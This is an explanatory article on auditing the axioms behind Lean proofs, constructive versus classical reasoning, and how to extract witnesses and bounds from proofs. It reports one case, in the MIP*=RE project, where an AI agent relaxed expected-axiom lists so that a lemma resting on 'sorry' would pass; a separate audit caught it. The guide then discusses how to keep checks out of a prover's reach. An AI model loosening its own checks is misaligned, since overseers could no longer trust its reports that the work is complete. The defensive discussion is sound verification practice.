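Other tactics have the same effect. Brasca traced many needless dependencies on choice to very basic lemmas about lists whose proofs use `grind`, a general-purpose tactic. After small edits to Lean and Mathlib, 1,981 declarations no longer depended on choice. Brasca keeps these edits in a parallel version of the library and does not expect Lean's developers to adopt them.

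Gonzalez has reported the `omega` problem to the developers, with a fix that changes one file. It is unclear whether they have adopted it. Lean's release notes describe improvements that let a newer tactic, `lia`, replace `omega` in more cases, but that wouldn't remove choice from the proofs that already use `omega`. Anyone can test their own copy of Lean with an example of the kind that Gonzalez gives:

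```lean
theorem sub_zero_iff (a b : Nat) : a - b = 0 ↔ a ≤ b := by omega
#print axioms sub_zero_iff
```

If `Classical.choice` appears in the output, `omega` still adds it.

### Keeping a footprint from changing unnoticed

The axioms a theorem depends on can change even if nobody edits the theorem. If a library update gives `limit_order` a new proof that uses `omega`, then `limit_order` and everything built on it may come to depend on the choice axiom. The theorems remain true, and Lean gives no warning.

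Developers can guard against this by writing the expected footprint into the file. The command `#guard_msgs` compares Lean's actual output with the text above it and reports an error if they differ. For the theorem that 3 is odd, which uses no axioms, the test is:

```lean
/-- info: 'three_is_odd' does not depend on any axioms -/
#guard_msgs in
#print axioms three_is_odd
```

If someone replaces the proof with one that uses `propext`, the build fails and the developers have to decide whether to accept the change. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, a 2026 project, applies this kind of test to all 56 of its declarations. The tests confirm that the proofs contain no `sorry` and no added axioms. The proofs can still be non-constructive, because the permitted axioms include the classical ones.

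The project's theorem concerns games like the Stag Hunt. Suppose two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both do best by cooperating, but each may choose the hare because it is safer. The project adds a program that takes binding commitments from the players. It might, for example, send both after the stag if both have committed to it, and otherwise send both after hares. Committing to the stag then earns 4 or 3 points and committing to the hare always earns 3, so a player never does worse by committing to the stag. The project proves a general result of this kind for two or more players.

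The result relies on an assumption about the world, namely that the commitments the program receives faithfully reflect what the players intend. The project puts the assumption in a single interface called `TrustedOracle`. In simplified form, such an interface might look like this:

```lean
inductive Move | cooperate | defect
class TrustedOracle {Agent : Type} (report intent : Agent → Move) : Prop where
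  truthful : ∀ a, report a = intent a
```

Anyone who applies a theorem that assumes this interface must prove that the reports are truthful. A reviewer can find every theorem that depends on the assumption by searching for one name.

The project also includes an example that satisfies the requirement and a counterexample that doesn't. In the simplified version, a source that always reports "cooperate" would fail if any player intended to defect. The two cases show that the requirement can be met but isn't trivial, though they don't show that any real source of commitments meets it. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, a companion abstract by Ondras, gives a simple deterministic source as the worked example and only sketches how secure hardware or digital credentials might meet the requirement in practice.

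Larger projects use similar tests. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) tests 1,111 declarations against their expected axiom footprints. Some of these declarations come from outside libraries, including one on Brownian motion that still contains unfinished proofs. The tests confirm that none of the 1,111 depends on those unfinished proofs.

*Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (2026) checks its whole development rather than a chosen list of theorems. Every build examines 6,709 declarations, including private ones, and fails if any of them depends on an axiom outside the standard three. A new lemma is covered automatically, but because choice is one of the three, the build still passes if a constructive theorem starts to depend on it. A team that cares about its constructive core, the part proved without any classical step, therefore also needs to test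 exactly which axioms each theorem in it uses.

These tests work only if the author of the proofs cannot change them. In the MIP\* = RE project, Lu and colleagues used a build test that compared footprints with lists of expected axioms. One AI agent relaxed two of the lists while a helper lemma still depended on `sorry`. Another audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the agents restored the lists and proved the lemma. This was the only such case recorded in the project, but a reviewer should keep the expected footprints in a file that the proving system cannot edit, as with a challenge file.

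### How Agda, Rocq and Isabelle differ

How much an auditor can learn from a footprint depends on the proof assistant, because each one brings in classical reasoning in a different way:

| Proof assistant | Where classical reasoning comes from | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | The user assumes excluded middle or imports a module that does | With `--safe`, Agda rejects such an assumption unless it is a hypothesis |
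| Rocq | The user adds a classical axiom or imports a library that has one | `Print Assumptions` lists excluded middle separately from choice |
| Lean | `Classical.em` is always available, and common tactics use it | `#print axioms` lists `Classical.choice` |
| Isabelle/HOL | It is part of the basic logic | No separate entry |

Proofs in Agda and Rocq are constructive by default. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, has recommended these two systems to people who prioritize constructive mathematics, according to *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* An accidental classical step is easier to notice there because it has to come from an axiom that somebody added or imported.

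Isabelle/HOL's basic axioms include excluded middle, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, so a search for added axioms cannot separate constructive proofs from classical ones. *Theory Axiom_And_Assumption_Audit*, a file in Isabelle's archive of proofs, contains a program that searches all the theories behind a result for axioms that users have added. A proof that splits into cases on whether √2^√2 is rational would pass this audit, since it needs no added axiom. To find the classical step, an auditor would have to read the proof or rebuild it in a system that does not assume excluded middle.

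## Writing a constructive core and flagging the classical steps

An auditor who traces a finished Lean proof back to the axiom of choice still has to work out which steps need it and which picked it up from a tactic by accident. Authors can avoid most of this work by deciding in advance where they will allow classical reasoning. For a development that somebody will audit, the procedure is:

1. State and prove the core lemmas without choice or excluded middle.
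2. When a theorem needs a classical principle, make the principle one of that theorem's own hypotheses.
3. Use the weakest principle that is enough for the proof.
4. Keep theorems that use classical principles in separate files, and never import those files into the core.
5. Make the build fail if a core theorem starts to depend on a new axiom, using footprint tests.

### A hidden axiom and an explicit hypothesis

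Suppose `alarm n` means that a fault occurred in minute n, and someone has shown that the minutes cannot all be free of faults. The theorem says that a fault occurred in some minute. Most Lean users would prove it like this:

```lean
theorem alarm_hidden (alarm : Nat → Prop)
    (h : ¬ ∀ n, ¬ alarm n) : ∃ n, alarm n :=
  Classical.byContradiction fun hn => h fun n ha => hn ⟨n, ha⟩
```

The same argument works with excluded middle as a hypothesis, here called `em`:

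```lean
theorem alarm_explicit (em : ∀ p : Prop, p ∨ ¬ p)
    (alarm : Nat → Prop)
    (h : ¬ ∀ n, ¬ alarm n) : ∃ n, alarm n :=
  (em (∃ n, alarm n)).elim id
    fun hn => (h fun n ha => hn ⟨n, ha⟩).elim
```

A reader sees quite different things in the two cases:

| | `alarm_hidden` | `alarm_explicit` |
|---|---|---|
| In the statement | Nothing about excluded middle | Excluded middle, as the first hypothesis |
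| From `#print axioms` | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` | No axioms |
| When using the theorem | Nothing to supply | A proof of excluded middle, or the same hypothesis again |

The explicit version adds almost no extra work for classical mathematicians. They can write `alarm_explicit Classical.em` to get the ordinary theorem, and the three axioms then appear in the footprint of anything they prove with it. But a footprint never includes hypotheses, so an auditor also has to read the theorem's hypotheses.

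In Brasca's discussion of choice in Mathlib, Niels Voss argued that the output of `#print axioms` should not become part of a lemma's public interface. A hypothesis avoids this problem because it is part of the lemma's statement, which is already public.

This theorem needs excluded middle. If `alarm n` is the same proposition p for every n, the theorem lets us infer "p is true" from "p cannot be false", and applying that inference to "q or not q" gives excluded middle for any q. A weaker principle is enough if the alarms come from a log where a program can look up a yes or no for each minute.

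### The omniscience principles and Markov's principle

Such a log is a binary sequence, an infinite list of 0s and 1s. Diener (2018), in *Constructive Reverse Mathematics*, classifies theorems by the classical principle each one needs, and states several of the principles as claims about binary sequences:

| Principle | Claim about every binary sequence | A theorem equivalent to it |
|---|---|---|
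| Limited principle of omniscience (LPO) | Either every term is 0, or some term is 1 | Every bounded sequence of real numbers that only rises or only falls converges |
| Weak limited principle of omniscience (WLPO) | Either every term is 0, or not every term is 0 | Some function from the interval [0, 1] to the real numbers is discontinuous |
| Lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO) | If at most one term is 1, then all the even-numbered terms are 0 or all the odd-numbered terms are 0 | Every real number is at most 0 or at least 0 |
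| Markov's principle (MP) | If not every term is 0, some term is 1 | A real number that cannot be 0 is some positive distance from 0 |

A program that could carry out LPO would solve the halting problem. Let the nth term of a sequence be 1 if a given program has stopped by step n, and 0 otherwise. For this sequence, LPO implies that the program either runs forever or stops, and a constructive proof would have to show which.

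Brouwer argued against such claims with sequences built from unsolved problems. In one, a term is 1 if Fermat's equation has a solution for the corresponding exponent, and 0 otherwise. Nobody knew then whether the sequence contained a 1, but Wiles's proof has since shown that every term is 0. Constructive mathematicians gradually replaced these examples with claims about arbitrary sequences, which do not become obsolete when someone solves a problem.

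LPO is equivalent to WLPO and Markov's principle together. The proof that the two imply LPO takes one line of Lean:

```lean
def LPO  : Prop := ∀ a : Nat → Bool,
  (∀ n, a n = false) ∨ ∃ n, a n = true
def WLPO : Prop := ∀ a : Nat → Bool,
  (∀ n, a n = false) ∨ ¬ ∀ n, a n = false
def MP   : Prop := ∀ a : Nat → Bool,
  (¬ ∀ n, a n = false) → ∃ n, a n = true
theorem lpo_of_wlpo_mp (w : WLPO) (m : MP) : LPO :=
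  fun a => (w a).imp id (m a)
```

From the label "classical", a reader learns only that a proof may leave out some information. Naming the principle shows what kind. If a proof uses only Markov's principle, a program can find the minute of the fault by reading the log from the beginning. The search will end, but the proof gives no limit on how long it will take. If the proof uses only WLPO, it may depend on knowing whether the log contains a fault, without locating one. If it uses LPO, it may depend on knowing both whether there is a fault and where it is, and no program can supply that information for every log.

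LLPO concerns choices that depend on an exact value. Suppose a program calculates a number to more and more decimal places and has produced only zeros so far. It may never determine whether the number is at most 0 or at least 0. But it can always determine that the number is below 0.001 or above 0, which may be enough for an engineer who can accept a small error.

The name can also suggest how to repair a theorem. Full excluded middle is equivalent to the claim that every bounded set of real numbers with at least one member has a supremum in the constructive sense. If the application involves only a rising sequence, LPO is enough. Diener also reports that existence theorems equivalent to weak König's lemma, which follows from LLPO and countable choice, often become fully constructive if one assumes there is at most one solution.

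Countable choice, which makes one pick for each natural number, also affects the table. *(Seemingly) Impossible Theorems in Constructive Mathematics* (2019) uses it to derive LPO for real numbers, which says that every real number is negative, zero or positive, from LPO for sequences. Lean's core logic does not include countable choice, so an author who takes LPO as a hypothesis should state the version that the proof uses.

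### Keeping classical files apart

Agda's standard library describes two ways to use excluded middle. A postulate asserts it once for any file to import, but code that relies on the postulate fails Agda's `--safe` check. A module parameter instead makes excluded middle an assumption of a whole file. Every theorem in the file is then conditional on excluded middle, and the file passes the check. The drawback, according to the library, is that every module using the principle has to repeat the parameter.

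*TypeTopology* (Escardo, 2010) shows that this is practical on a large scale. This Agda library had 866 files and about 260,000 lines in September 2025. It bans postulates, and any theorem or module that needs excluded middle, choice, LPO or WLPO must assume it explicitly. The main index includes only modules that pass `--safe`, and a separate index also covers the unsafe ones.

### Excluded middle as a hypothesis in a proof about set theory

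ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice, and Con(ZF) is the statement that its axioms do not lead to a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove Con(ZF), by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *CIC + EM + Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean's core logic can prove Con(ZF) from excluded middle alone. This was unexpected because the logic had seemed much weaker than ZF without choice.

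The difficulty is ZF's axiom of replacement. Suppose a rule relates each member x of a set to exactly one y. By replacement, these y's form a set. Carneiro represents a set as a tree with a function that lists its branches, so building the new set requires a function from each x to its y. Without choice, Lean does not turn a proof that exactly one y exists for each x into such a function.

Carneiro gets around this with a proof of accessibility, which Lean does allow a computation to use. Roughly, such a proof shows that every chain of steps down from a given starting point ends. Carneiro defines a recursion down these chains. At each possible step, it adds a set if a certain proposition holds and the empty set if not, without having to decide which. This gives a bound on the size of the y's, in a suitable sense, and the proof can then pick the y's out of the sets below that bound.

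This works unless some level of the hierarchy of sets is already a model of ZF, meaning a structure in which all the axioms hold. Either way ZF has a model, so it is consistent. The argument doesn't settle which case holds, but Carneiro also defines a single model that works in both. The final theorem is:

```lean
theorem PSet.con_ZF (em : forall p : Prop, p \/ Not p) : Con ZF
```

Lean lists no axioms for it, and a `#guard_msgs` test in the source confirms this. The development has about 2,000 lines and does not use Mathlib, where choice is so common that the axiom list would have been uninformative. Even so, `propext` got in by accident in three ways:

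| What brought in `propext` | What Carneiro did instead |
|---|---|
| Rewriting with an "if and only if" statement | Combined the equivalences explicitly |
| Splitting into cases on an equation between two different numerals other than 0 | Used `decide` |
| Library lemmas about the larger of two natural numbers | Wrote a three-line definition of the maximum |

`propext` is compatible with constructive logic, so an auditor looking only for the axiom of choice could have ignored it. But the theorem is presented as needing no axioms at all, and these leaks would have made that false.

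The explicit hypothesis also shows which parts of the proof are constructive. The recursion and the general theorem about replacement do not take `em`, but the lemma that any two ordinals (the numbers that measure the height of sets) are comparable does, as does the treatment of "or" and "there exists" in ZF's formulas.

Carneiro could then weaken the hypothesis to the assumption that excluded middle is not false. This is enough because Con(ZF) is the statement that no derivation of a contradiction from ZF exists. Excluded middle implies Con(ZF), so such a derivation would make excluded middle false. Constructive logic proves that excluded middle is not false for each proposition separately, but not for all propositions at once.

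A still weaker assumption, about membership chains, is also enough. Cameron Zwarich showed that a related assumption implies Markov's principle, so Carneiro's assumption implies that Markov's principle is not false. It is an open question whether Lean's core logic can prove Con(ZF) with no extra assumption.

### Calculus that contradicts excluded middle

Synthetic differential geometry does calculus with infinitesimals instead of limits. An infinitesimal is a number d with d² = 0. For example, (x + d)² = x² + 2xd, so the slope of x² is 2x. The theory's central axiom, called Kock–Lawvere, is that every function g on the infinitesimals is a straight line, meaning that there is exactly one b with g(d) = g(0) + bd for every infinitesimal d.

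Brasca and Clemente (2026), in *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean*, include the standard proof that this contradicts excluded middle:

1. The infinitesimals are not all 0. If they were, b = 0 and b = 1 would both work for the function that is always 0.
2. By excluded middle, there is therefore an infinitesimal d₀ that is not 0.
3. Excluded middle also allows a function g with g(0) = 0 and g(d) = 1 for every other infinitesimal d.
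4. By the axiom, some b satisfies g(d) = bd for every d, so bd₀ = 1.
5. Squaring gives b²d₀² = 1. But d₀² = 0, so 0 = 1.

In Lean with its usual axioms, no number system satisfies the Kock–Lawvere axiom, so every theorem about one is vacuous. A proof that avoids choice is still useful because it applies in some toposes, which are mathematical settings where excluded middle can fail and such number systems can exist. A single accidental use of choice would make the proof useless for this purpose, so the footprint test is essential here.

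Brasca and Clemente proved Taylor's theorem for functions of one and several variables without choice. They added one axiom, unique choice, which produces the member of any type that has exactly one member. They needed it to turn "for each x there is exactly one slope" into a function that gives the slope.

Their own proofs caused less trouble than Mathlib's type-class instances. An instance is a stored fact, such as "the rational numbers form a field", that Lean looks up and uses automatically. Several had proofs that used choice for trivial reasons:

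| What the project needed | How choice got in | The change |
|---|---|---|
| To write the number 2 in a ring | The tactic `lia` had proved that n + 1 ≥ 2 for nonzero n | Anatole Dedecker fixed it in Mathlib |
| Addition of multisets (lists whose order does not matter) in any order | Mathlib had defined this instance inside a stronger one, whose cancellation rule used choice | They separated the two instances |
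| The rational numbers as a field | Proofs of simple arithmetic facts used choice | They gave seven declarations new proofs |
| The rule (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹ for rational numbers | A general instance decided classically whether a number was 0 | They added an instance without choice and gave it priority |

The last leak occurred even though an ordinary procedure can test whether a rational number is 0. It would also have occurred if a and b were known to be nonzero, because the choice was in the instance rather than in the particular calculation.

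Some proofs needed more than a new instance. A Mathlib theorem for comparing two sums uses choice to decide whether two indices are equal, so Brasca and Clemente wrote a version that requires a procedure that does this. They also had to rewrite some proofs about families of multisets, because the originals picked an ordered list for every multiset in the family at once.

These changes removed choice from more than 16,000 declarations without altering any definition in Mathlib. But the project now needs its own versions of Lean, Mathlib and another basic library. According to the project's documentation, *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean 4*, Mathlib's usual download of compiled files does not work, and users who do not run a special script must spend hours recompiling the library. Shuhao Song has built an alternative that leaves Mathlib unchanged. Users reprove selected theorems without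 choice, and a custom command follows the new proofs when it lists axioms.

A linter, a program that looks for unwanted patterns in code, warns the project's developers about any declaration that depends on choice. They switch it off for one file, `EM.lean`, which proves that the Kock–Lawvere axiom contradicts excluded middle, and they allow the tactic `classical` only in that lemma. They could probably have avoided this exception by making excluded middle a hypothesis, since unique choice would then be enough to define the function g in step 3.

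*A Certifying Proof Assistant for Synthetic Mathematics in Lean* describes a stricter separation. Its system, SynthLean, embeds a smaller constructive language in Lean, and users choose which axioms to add to that language. They can still write proofs with Lean's tactics, and the system proves that definitions made in the embedded language are meaningful in every model of that language.

### Giving these rules to an AI prover

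AI systems can work within such limits. Claude wrote most of the Lean code for Carneiro's proof and proposed several of its main constructions, including the recursion. Some of the earlier arguments were wrong, and one gap in a handwritten proof was found only during formalisation. Carneiro decided what to prove and how to state it, and the test for axioms did not depend on Claude's account of its own work.

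A team can give an AI prover a challenge file containing the core statements, the definitions of LPO and the other permitted principles, and a list of allowed axioms. It should also tell the prover to avoid `classical` and `grind` and, when stuck, to report which principle is missing rather than add a hypothesis. Because the challenge file fixes the hypotheses, a prover that adds `em` to a core theorem will fail the comparison with that file.

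The linter is less suitable as the final test because it only gives warnings and the prover may be able to edit its settings. In Brasca (2025), *Checking which axioms are used in a project*, Sebastian Ullrich pointed out that nanoda accepts a list of permitted axioms. If the team leaves `Classical.choice` off that list, nanoda will reject any proof that depends on it. The team can also check its own tests by asking the prover to prove `alarm_explicit` without the `em` hypothesis. That can't be proved without choice, so if the tests accept a proof of it, something is wrong with them.

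A prover can satisfy the axiom test and still assume too much. For example, it might write this hypothesis in a new helper lemma, where no challenge file fixes the statement:

```lean
theorem alarm_instance [∀ p : Prop, Decidable p]
    (alarm : Nat → Prop)
    (h : ¬ ∀ n, ¬ alarm n) : ∃ n, alarm n :=
  (Decidable.em (∃ n, alarm n)).elim id
    fun hn => (h fun n ha => hn ⟨n, ha⟩).elim
```

The square brackets mark an argument that Lean fills in from its stored instances, so readers tend to skip it. Here the argument is a procedure for deciding every proposition. Assuming such a procedure is stronger than assuming excluded middle, yet the lemma's footprint contains no axioms. Anyone who uses this lemma in a file where classical instances are active will bring in the axiom of choice without writing anything to invoke it. An auditor should therefore search the hypotheses of core lemmas for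 classical principles, including the hypotheses in square brackets.

A hypothesis called "excluded middle" may assume more than excluded middle for propositions. The Agda standard library's *Axiom.ExcludedMiddle* applies it to every type at a given universe level, including types of data. For the type of alarm thresholds that meet a specification, this would give either a specific threshold or a proof that none exists. nLab's *excluded middle* explains that a version covering sets of data, rather than only propositions, implies the axiom of choice.

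Finally, a hypothesis may be false in the setting where someone uses the theorem. Lean's manual gives the example of parametricity, which says that a function written for lists of every type must treat all types alike. With Lean's standard axioms, a function can reverse lists of numbers and leave every other list unchanged. If a constructive lemma assumes parametricity and a later theorem combines the lemma with excluded middle, the later theorem is vacuous.

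The usual way to check that theorems apply to anything is to find an example that satisfies all their hypotheses. No such example exists for the Kock–Lawvere axiom in Lean with its standard axioms, so the evidence has to come from the toposes that mathematicians have constructed on paper. Brasca and Clemente plan to formalise these toposes next.

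## Deciding whether a flagged step matters

A flag marks a step as non-constructive, which does not make it an error. The reviewer has to ask whether the classical principle behind the step could have introduced a contradiction, and whether anyone using the result needs the witness or decision that the step leaves out. Logicians answered much of the first question in the 1930s. The answer to the second depends mainly on the form of the claim.

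### Whether excluded middle can cause a contradiction

In 1929 Valery Glivenko compared classical and constructive proofs of formulas built only from "and", "or", "not" and "if". He showed that such a formula has a classical proof exactly when its double negation has a constructive one. Excluded middle is the simplest example. Constructive logic cannot prove "p or not p" for an arbitrary p, but it can prove that "p or not p" is not false:

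```lean
theorem not_not_em (p : Prop) : ¬ ¬ (p ∨ ¬ p) :=
  fun h => h (Or.inr fun hp => h (Or.inl hp))
```

Suppose "p or not p" were false. Then p could not hold, since p would make "p or not p" true. But if p cannot hold, then "not p" holds, which also makes "p or not p" true.

Glivenko's theorem does not carry over directly to statements with "for every", because constructive logic can show that "P(n) or not P(n)" is not false for each number n separately, but it cannot always show this for all n at once. Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently solved this problem by putting the double negations inside the formula. The version in *Friedman's A-Translation* (Selinger, 1992) puts "not not" in front of every basic statement (such as an equation), every "or" and every "there is". "There is an x with property P" then becomes, roughly, "it is impossible that no x has property P", which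 means the same thing in classical logic.

Peano arithmetic, the usual classical theory of the natural numbers, and Heyting arithmetic, its constructive counterpart, have the same axioms and differ only in their logic. Heyting arithmetic can prove the translation of each axiom. For instance, the translation of an induction axiom is another induction axiom. So anyone can convert a proof in Peano arithmetic, step by step, into a constructive proof of the translated conclusion.

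If Peano arithmetic proved 0 = 1, Heyting arithmetic, its constructive counterpart, would therefore prove that 0 = 1 is not false. But Heyting arithmetic also proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it would contradict itself. Peano arithmetic is thus consistent if Heyting arithmetic is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* dates Gödel's proof of this to 1933. Anyone who trusts Heyting arithmetic need not fear that adding excluded middle to it will produce a contradiction.

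In set theory, by contrast, adding excluded middle can make a theory far stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory*, adding it to CZF, a constructive set theory, gives full ZF. ZF can prove that CZF is consistent. If an elementary argument showed that ZF is consistent whenever CZF is, then ZF could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless ZF is inconsistent.

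The extra strength comes from combining excluded middle with the other axioms. In CZF, the functions from any set A to any set B form a set, but the subsets of A need not. With excluded middle, every subset of A corresponds to a function that assigns 1 to the subset's members and 0 to the rest of A. These functions form a set, so the subsets of A do too, which is a much stronger assumption than the one about functions. Without excluded middle, we can't assume that each member of A is either in a given subset or not, so we can't assume that every subset has such a function.

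A constructive set theory can also be strong. IZF, another constructive version of ZF, keeps the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets, and it is as strong as ZF. So a reviewer who wants to know how much a proof assumes has to look at all the axioms it uses.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that Lean with its three standard axioms proves exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers as ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) together with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These cardinals are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

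Logicians already knew that Lean is consistent if this set theory is. Bresolin and Mamino wanted a stronger result, because a consistent theory can still prove things that nobody should believe. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually find one, but the search would run forever. Their theorem assures anyone who accepts the set theory that Lean does not prove false statements of this kind, so such a person should believe the twin prime conjecture if Lean proved it.

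### Friedman's translation, step by step

Many useful theorems have the form "for every input x there is an output y that passes a test", where a program can run the test. For example, for every number x there is a prime y at least as large as x. In 1978 Harvey Friedman published a short method for turning any classical proof of such a claim in arithmetic into a constructive one. Selinger presents the method for a fixed x. Let C stand for "some y passes the test for x".

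1. Start with a classical proof of C. The double-negation translation turns it into a constructive proof of "not not C". (The translation also puts a double negation on the test itself, but this drops out because a program can decide whether y passes.)
2. Write "not" as "implies absurdity". The conclusion is now "if C implies absurdity, then absurdity".
3. Choose any statement A. Throughout the proof, replace absurdity with A, and replace every other basic statement P with "P or A". The result is still a constructive proof. Constructive logic has only one special rule for absurdity, that everything follows from it, and after the replacement everything follows from A.
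4. Let A be C itself. The conclusion becomes "if C* implies C, then C", where C* means "there is a y such that y passes the test or C holds".
5. C* does imply C. If y passes the test, then C holds, and the only alternative is that C holds anyway. So C follows, and the whole proof is constructive.

Peano arithmetic is therefore conservative over Heyting arithmetic for claims of this form, meaning that the two prove exactly the same ones. Grathwohl (2013), in *The Computational Content of Classical Proofs*, credits the result to Georg Kreisel in 1958. Friedman (1998), in *classical over intuitionistic*, thinks Gödel usually gets the credit, and describes his own proof as "about .01% as difficult". Friedman's method also works for second-order arithmetic, type theory and various set theories.

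The method fails if no program can carry out the test. Suppose C means "there is a y such that R(y, z) holds for every z". Step 5 would then start with a y for which, at each z, either R(y, z) or C holds. If the second alternative occurs at some z, C holds. If it occurs at no z, R(y, z) holds for every z, so C holds again. But deciding which case applies over infinitely many z is a classical step, and the translation cannot remove it.

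A constructive proof that every x has a suitable y contains a program for computing y from x. Recovering that program is called program extraction, and Friedman's translation extends it to classical proofs. *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation* (2026) cites case studies in which Ulrich Berger, Helmut Schwichtenberg and Monika Seisenberger extracted programs from proofs about greatest common divisors, the Warshall algorithm (which works out which points in a network can reach which others) and Dickson's lemma, a result about sequences of lists of numbers.

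### What to do with each form of claim

In this table, a property is checkable if a program can always decide whether a given object has it.

| Form of claim | Example | What a classical proof may leave out | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable property always holds | No positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ | Nothing that a user could need | Accept the flag |
| Every input has some output with a checkable property | Every number has a prime at least as large | How long a search for the output will take | Accept the flag if any finite search will do; otherwise ask for a bound |
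| Some object exists with a property that cannot be checked | After some minute, no fault ever occurs | The object itself | Ask for a witness or a checkable substitute, unless it is enough to know that the object exists |

An "always" claim amounts to saying that there is no counterexample, so its proof has no witness to supply. *Why are you being constructive?* (Paulson, 2022) points out that excluded middle does little harm in proofs of such negative claims. If "P or not P" implies "not Q", then "not Q" follows constructively, because if Q held, "P or not P" would be false, which is impossible. This works however many times a proof uses excluded middle, as long as each use applies to one proposition and not to infinitely many at once.

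If a theory includes basic arithmetic and proves an "always" claim about numbers, the theory's consistency is also enough to guarantee that the claim is true. If there were a counterexample, a program could confirm it by calculation, and the theory could prove the result of that calculation. The theory would then contradict itself.

In the second row, the truth of the claim already gives a program, however anyone proved it. The program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until an output passes the test. Mathlib has a function, `Nat.find`, that does this, so a Lean user can turn a proof that an alarm sounded in some minute into a program that finds the first such minute:

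```lean
def firstAlarm (alarm : Nat → Bool)
    (h : ∃ n, alarm n = true) : Nat :=
  Nat.find h
```

Like the earlier program `nextOdd`, this one runs even if the proof `h` uses the axiom of choice. But a user with a deadline also needs a limit on how long the search can take, and a classical proof may not give one.

Sometimes the proof contains a bound that nobody has written down. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying the known primes and adding 1. The result has a prime factor that is not among them, so the next prime is at most the product of the earlier ones plus 1. After 2, 3 and 5, this bound is 31, and the next prime is 7. *Quantitative results for stochastic processes* (Powell, 2024) uses the bound to show that the nth prime is below 2^(2^n).

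A harder example is a theorem J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 about li(x), a standard estimate of the number of primes below x. He proved that the true number is sometimes larger than the estimate, although nobody at the time knew of an x where this happens. One of the non-constructive steps in the proof was a case split on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

In 1952 Kreisel extracted a computable bound from Littlewood's proof. He reasoned that if the conclusion follows from the Riemann hypothesis, it should also follow when the hypothesis is only nearly true, with the zeros up to a certain height lying close to the line on which the hypothesis places them. A condition about finitely many zeros could then replace a condition about all of them. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis now lets readers discard the branch of Littlewood's proof that assumes the hypothesis is false. That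 alone doesn't produce a value of x, because Littlewood's proof had other non-constructive parts.

Placing a claim in the right row can take some thought. The earlier claim that some alarm threshold keeps missed attacks and false alarms below 1 per cent belongs in the second row if it refers to a fixed set of recorded attacks, because a program can then test any given threshold. It belongs in the third row if the threshold has to work for all future attacks.

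Powell gives an example from geometry of a claim that looks harder than it is. Suppose a map never increases the distance between two points and leaves every point in some ball fixed. In many spaces, applying the map repeatedly to any starting point moves it towards a limit in smaller and smaller steps. No step is ever longer than the one before, so checking a single step is enough to establish the claim "From some stage on, every step is at most 0.1". The claim therefore belongs in the second row, although it seems to belong in the third because it is about infinitely many steps.

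The 1999 theorem behind this example established only that the points converge. Powell's version has an explicit formula for how many steps are needed. In ordinary Euclidean space, if the ball has radius 1 and the starting point is less than 2 from its centre, every step after the first 409,600 is at most 0.1 long. Most maps surely need far fewer steps, but a program can use this number.

### A convergence theorem with no rate

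Extracting such numbers from classical proofs is called proof mining. It is most useful for claims in the third row, where a full witness may be impossible to obtain but a weaker one may be enough.

Suppose the readings x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on from a measuring instrument lie between 0 and 1 and never increase. A standard theorem implies that they converge, so after some reading xₙ they fall by at most another 0.1 in total. An engineer would like to know n to calibrate the instrument, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

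No single n works for every such sequence, because the readings can stay at 1 for a million terms and then drop to 0. Ernst Specker showed that having a program that computes the readings doesn't help. One way to see this is to number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let xₙ be 1 minus the sum of 2^(−i) over every program i, among the first n, that stops within n steps. The numbers 2^(−i) add up to 1, so xₙ is never below 0. It never increases, because a program that has stopped stays stopped.

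Now suppose a procedure could calculate, for each i, a stage n after which the sequence falls by less than 2^(−i) in total. To find out whether program i ever stops, one could choose such an n that is at least i and run the program for n steps. If the program hadn't stopped by then, it never would, because stopping later would make the sequence fall by 2^(−i). The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

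But the engineer may need the readings to stay steady only during the calibration. Suppose the calibration takes five readings. Then at least one of the ten starting points 0, 5, 10, ..., 45 must work, meaning that the readings fall by at most 0.1 over the next five readings. If none did, the readings would fall by more than 0.1 between x₀ and x₅, again between x₅ and x₁₀, and so on up to x₅₀. These ten falls would total more than 1, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1.

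The same argument works if a later start requires a longer window. For example, a calibration that starts at n might need n + 1 further readings, so it runs from xₙ to x₂ₙ₊₁. If the first window starts at 0 and each later one starts where the previous one ended, the first ten starting points are 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511, and the tenth window ends at 1,023. If the readings fell by more than 0.1 in all ten windows, they would again fall by more than 1 in total. So for every such sequence, some n no greater than 511 works.

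In general, the engineer can choose any tolerance and any rule for the length of the window. Lining up the windows end to end always gives a bound on n that depends on the tolerance and the rule but not on the readings. The bound can be very large, and windows that grow exponentially give a tower of exponentials, according to a 2007 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao that Powell reproduces.

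In classical logic, the sequence converges if and only if the finite version holds for every tolerance and every window rule. If the sequence did not converge, then for some tolerance there would be a stretch of readings after every n that falls by more than that tolerance. A window rule that always reached the end of this stretch would make the finite version fail. Tao arrived at the finite version independently and later acknowledged that proof theorists already knew it as a case of Gödel's functional interpretation.

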